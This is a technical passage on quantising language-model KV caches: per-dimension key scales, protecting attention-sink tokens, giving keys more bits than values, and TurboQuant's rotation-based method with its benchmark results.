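Quantising the cache keeps every token but rounds its key and value vectors. Keys have massive values in fixed dimensions, but value vectors do not. Using one scale per token therefore works for value vectors, but in a key, a few large entries would set the scale for all the others. Suppose a key has one entry of 20 and the rest are about 1. With four bits and one scale, the step is 2.9 and every small entry rounds to zero.

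Many methods avoid this by giving each key dimension its own scale across a group of tokens. In Su and Yuan's measurements on Llama 2 7B with 2-bit numbers, this reduced the squared error in the keys to about a quarter of the error with one scale per token. Per-dimension scales are practical here because the computer usually converts the cached keys back to higher precision before multiplying them.

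In the KV cache, the sink token's small key entries reduce the precision of the larger ones quantised with them, whereas in the hidden state a huge value reduces the precision of small ones. Suppose the ordinary keys in one dimension lie between 18 and 22. Two bits allow four levels, so the step between levels is about 1.3. If the group also contains a sink token with a value of 1, the range grows from 4 to 21 and the step grows to 7. Su and Yuan found that groups with a sink token had 16% to 29% more error than groups without one.

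The remedy is to keep the sink tokens' keys and values in 16 bits. Some methods protect only the first token or the first few, so they miss sinks that appear later, such as the first full stop in Llama 2 7B. *RotateKV* (2025) and *KVSink* both use massive activations to find these later sinks. *KVSink* looks for the largest values in one known channel at the layer where they first appear, which takes very little computation. The table shows WikiText perplexity with KVQuant, a 2-bit method that already protects the first token, and with five tokens protected by *KVSink*.

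| Model | 16-bit cache | 2-bit, first token protected | 2-bit, five sink tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 7.46 | 6.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 16.26 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.75 | 9.75 | 8.83 |

The large gain in Llama 2 13B is surprising, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at that model's first token, which KVQuant already protects. But the prefix Chen, Liu and colleagues use for this model contains "the" and a full stop as well as the start marker. Their looser criterion for outlier tokens may include secondary sinks that the original definition excludes.

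Su and Yuan suggest that the sinks' contribution to attention may contain global information about the text. The first token can't carry such information in a model of this kind, because it can't attend to later tokens. A later sink could, but Su and Yuan measured nearly the same contribution for every token that receives it. The gains from protecting sinks are therefore easier to explain as the result of preserving a constant. Perplexity alone doesn't show that reasoning benefits most.

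### Spending more bits on keys

Keys also tend to need more bits than values. In *Quantize What Counts*, Hariri, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the error from rounding each on GSM8K problems. In Llama 3.3 70B, the error was 4.97 for 2-bit keys and 0.11 for 2-bit values. Even 4-bit keys had a larger error (0.21) than 2-bit values. They argue that training makes the key matrices larger than the value matrices, which makes the keys larger and increases their rounding errors.

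Attention also amplifies errors in keys. A key determines a score, and the softmax exponentiates it, so an error of 1 in the score changes that token's weight relative to the others by a factor of 2.7. An error in a value vector enters the output only in proportion to the token's weight, and errors from different tokens partly cancel. The effect on GSM8K is large when the total number of bits stays the same:

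| Model size | 2-bit keys, 4-bit values | 4-bit keys, 2-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6% | 34% |
| 8B | 55% | 75% |
| 14B (first model) | 78% | 91% |
| 14B (second model) | 76% | 87% |

This shows that mathematics depends on accurate keys, but a task such as passkey retrieval might depend on them just as much. The result is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that disturbing queries and keys impairs a model's use of its prompt. However, because the experiment rounded large and small key entries together, it does not show that the largest entries are responsible.

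Keys do not always need more precision than values. In models with one to seven billion weights, Patel (2026) found in *TurboAngle* that the lengths of pairs of key entries were 10 to 20 times as sensitive to rounding as those of value entries. But when he varied the precision of the pairs' directions instead, TinyLlama benefited from more bits for values in its first four layers and not from more bits for keys. He measured only perplexity, so the results don't show which abilities suffered.

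### How TurboQuant uses rotation

TurboQuant, which Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, designed for the KV cache and for search databases, needs no sample text to set its scales. It compresses a vector in four steps:

1. Store the vector's length and divide by it, which leaves a vector of length 1.
2. Apply a random rotation.
3. Round each coordinate to the nearest of a few levels prepared in advance.
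4. Use one further bit per coordinate to correct a bias that rounding introduces into dot products.

The rotation allows the quantisation levels to be set in advance. A Hadamard rotation turns a vector with a single entry of 1 and 127 zeros into one with 128 entries of magnitude 0.088. After a fully random rotation, each coordinate of any $d$-dimensional unit vector follows the same known distribution, which is close to normal with variance $1/d$, so the same levels suit keys with and without massive values.

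For a vector of length 1 and $b$ bits per coordinate, Zandieh and colleagues prove that the expected squared error after the third step is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}$$

No method can guarantee an error below $1/4^b$ for every vector with $b$ bits, and TurboQuant is within a factor of about 2.7 of that limit. Its actual error is about 0.03 with three bits and 0.009 with four. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) points out that the practical version draws one rotation and uses it for every vector, so a vector that has a large error under that rotation can have it every time it is quantised.

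Zandieh and colleagues still gave outlier channels more bits in their language-model tests. They describe a 2.5-bit setting with three bits for 32 channels and two bits for the other 96, although that split averages 2.25 bits. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.06 with both a 16-bit and a 3.5-bit cache, and 49.44 with a 2.5-bit cache. With a cache compressed to a quarter of its size, the model also found a sentence hidden in texts of up to 104,000 tokens as well as it did with the uncompressed cache. Reading a long text and giving a short answer tests the cache differently from writing a long solution, where each rounded key can affect thousands of later steps.

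### Three-bit and four-bit caches on harder tasks

*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques, 2026) tested the method on harder tasks in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The four models tested had from 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights. In the retrieval tests, they had to find particular items in long conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen3 30B Instruct, averaged over text lengths of up to 256,000 tokens.

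| Cache | Bits for keys | Bits for values | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantised | 16 | 16 | 45.8% |
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | 43.1% |
| TurboQuant | 8 | 4 | 43.0% |
| TurboQuant | 4 | 4 | 42.3% |
| TurboQuant | 3 | 4 | 33.5% |
| TurboQuant | 3 | 3 | 31.2% |

Reducing the keys from four bits to three lowered the score by 8.8 points, and doing the same to the values lowered it by only another 2.3. The losses were greatest at 128,000 tokens and above. Llama 3.3 70B declined less, scoring about 52% with 4-bit keys and values, 48.6% with 3-bit keys and 4-bit values, and 50.3% with three bits for both. Since compressing the values further slightly raised its score, a two-point difference between settings is weak evidence that one is better.

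The reasoning tests were AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The Thinking version of Qwen3 30B kept over 98% of its average accuracy with FP8 or with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, and 96% with 4-bit keys and values. With 3-bit keys, it lost about 20 points on the hardest mathematics and programming tests but only about four on MATH-500. MiniMax-M2.7, which has over 200 billion weights, lost up to about eight points on the same hard tests.

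3-bit keys and values also lowered the Instruct version's retrieval score by about a third, on a task without a long calculation, so the steep fall on AIME may not mean that reasoning is especially fragile. MATH-500 and AIME both test mathematics, but the loss was much smaller on MATH-500, the easier test. This is consistent with small errors at each step building up over longer solutions. Kurtić and colleagues did not measure factual recall or fluency. They also did not report how often answers looped, as some models' answers do after 2-bit quantisation of their weights, so part of the loss could come from unfinished answers.

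These results also can't separate the effects of errors in large and small key entries. TurboQuant rotates each key before rounding it, which spreads the rounding error over all of the key's dimensions. To compare the effects, an experimenter would have to skip the rotation and add error vectors of equal length to the dimensions with massive values in one run and to the remaining dimensions in another.
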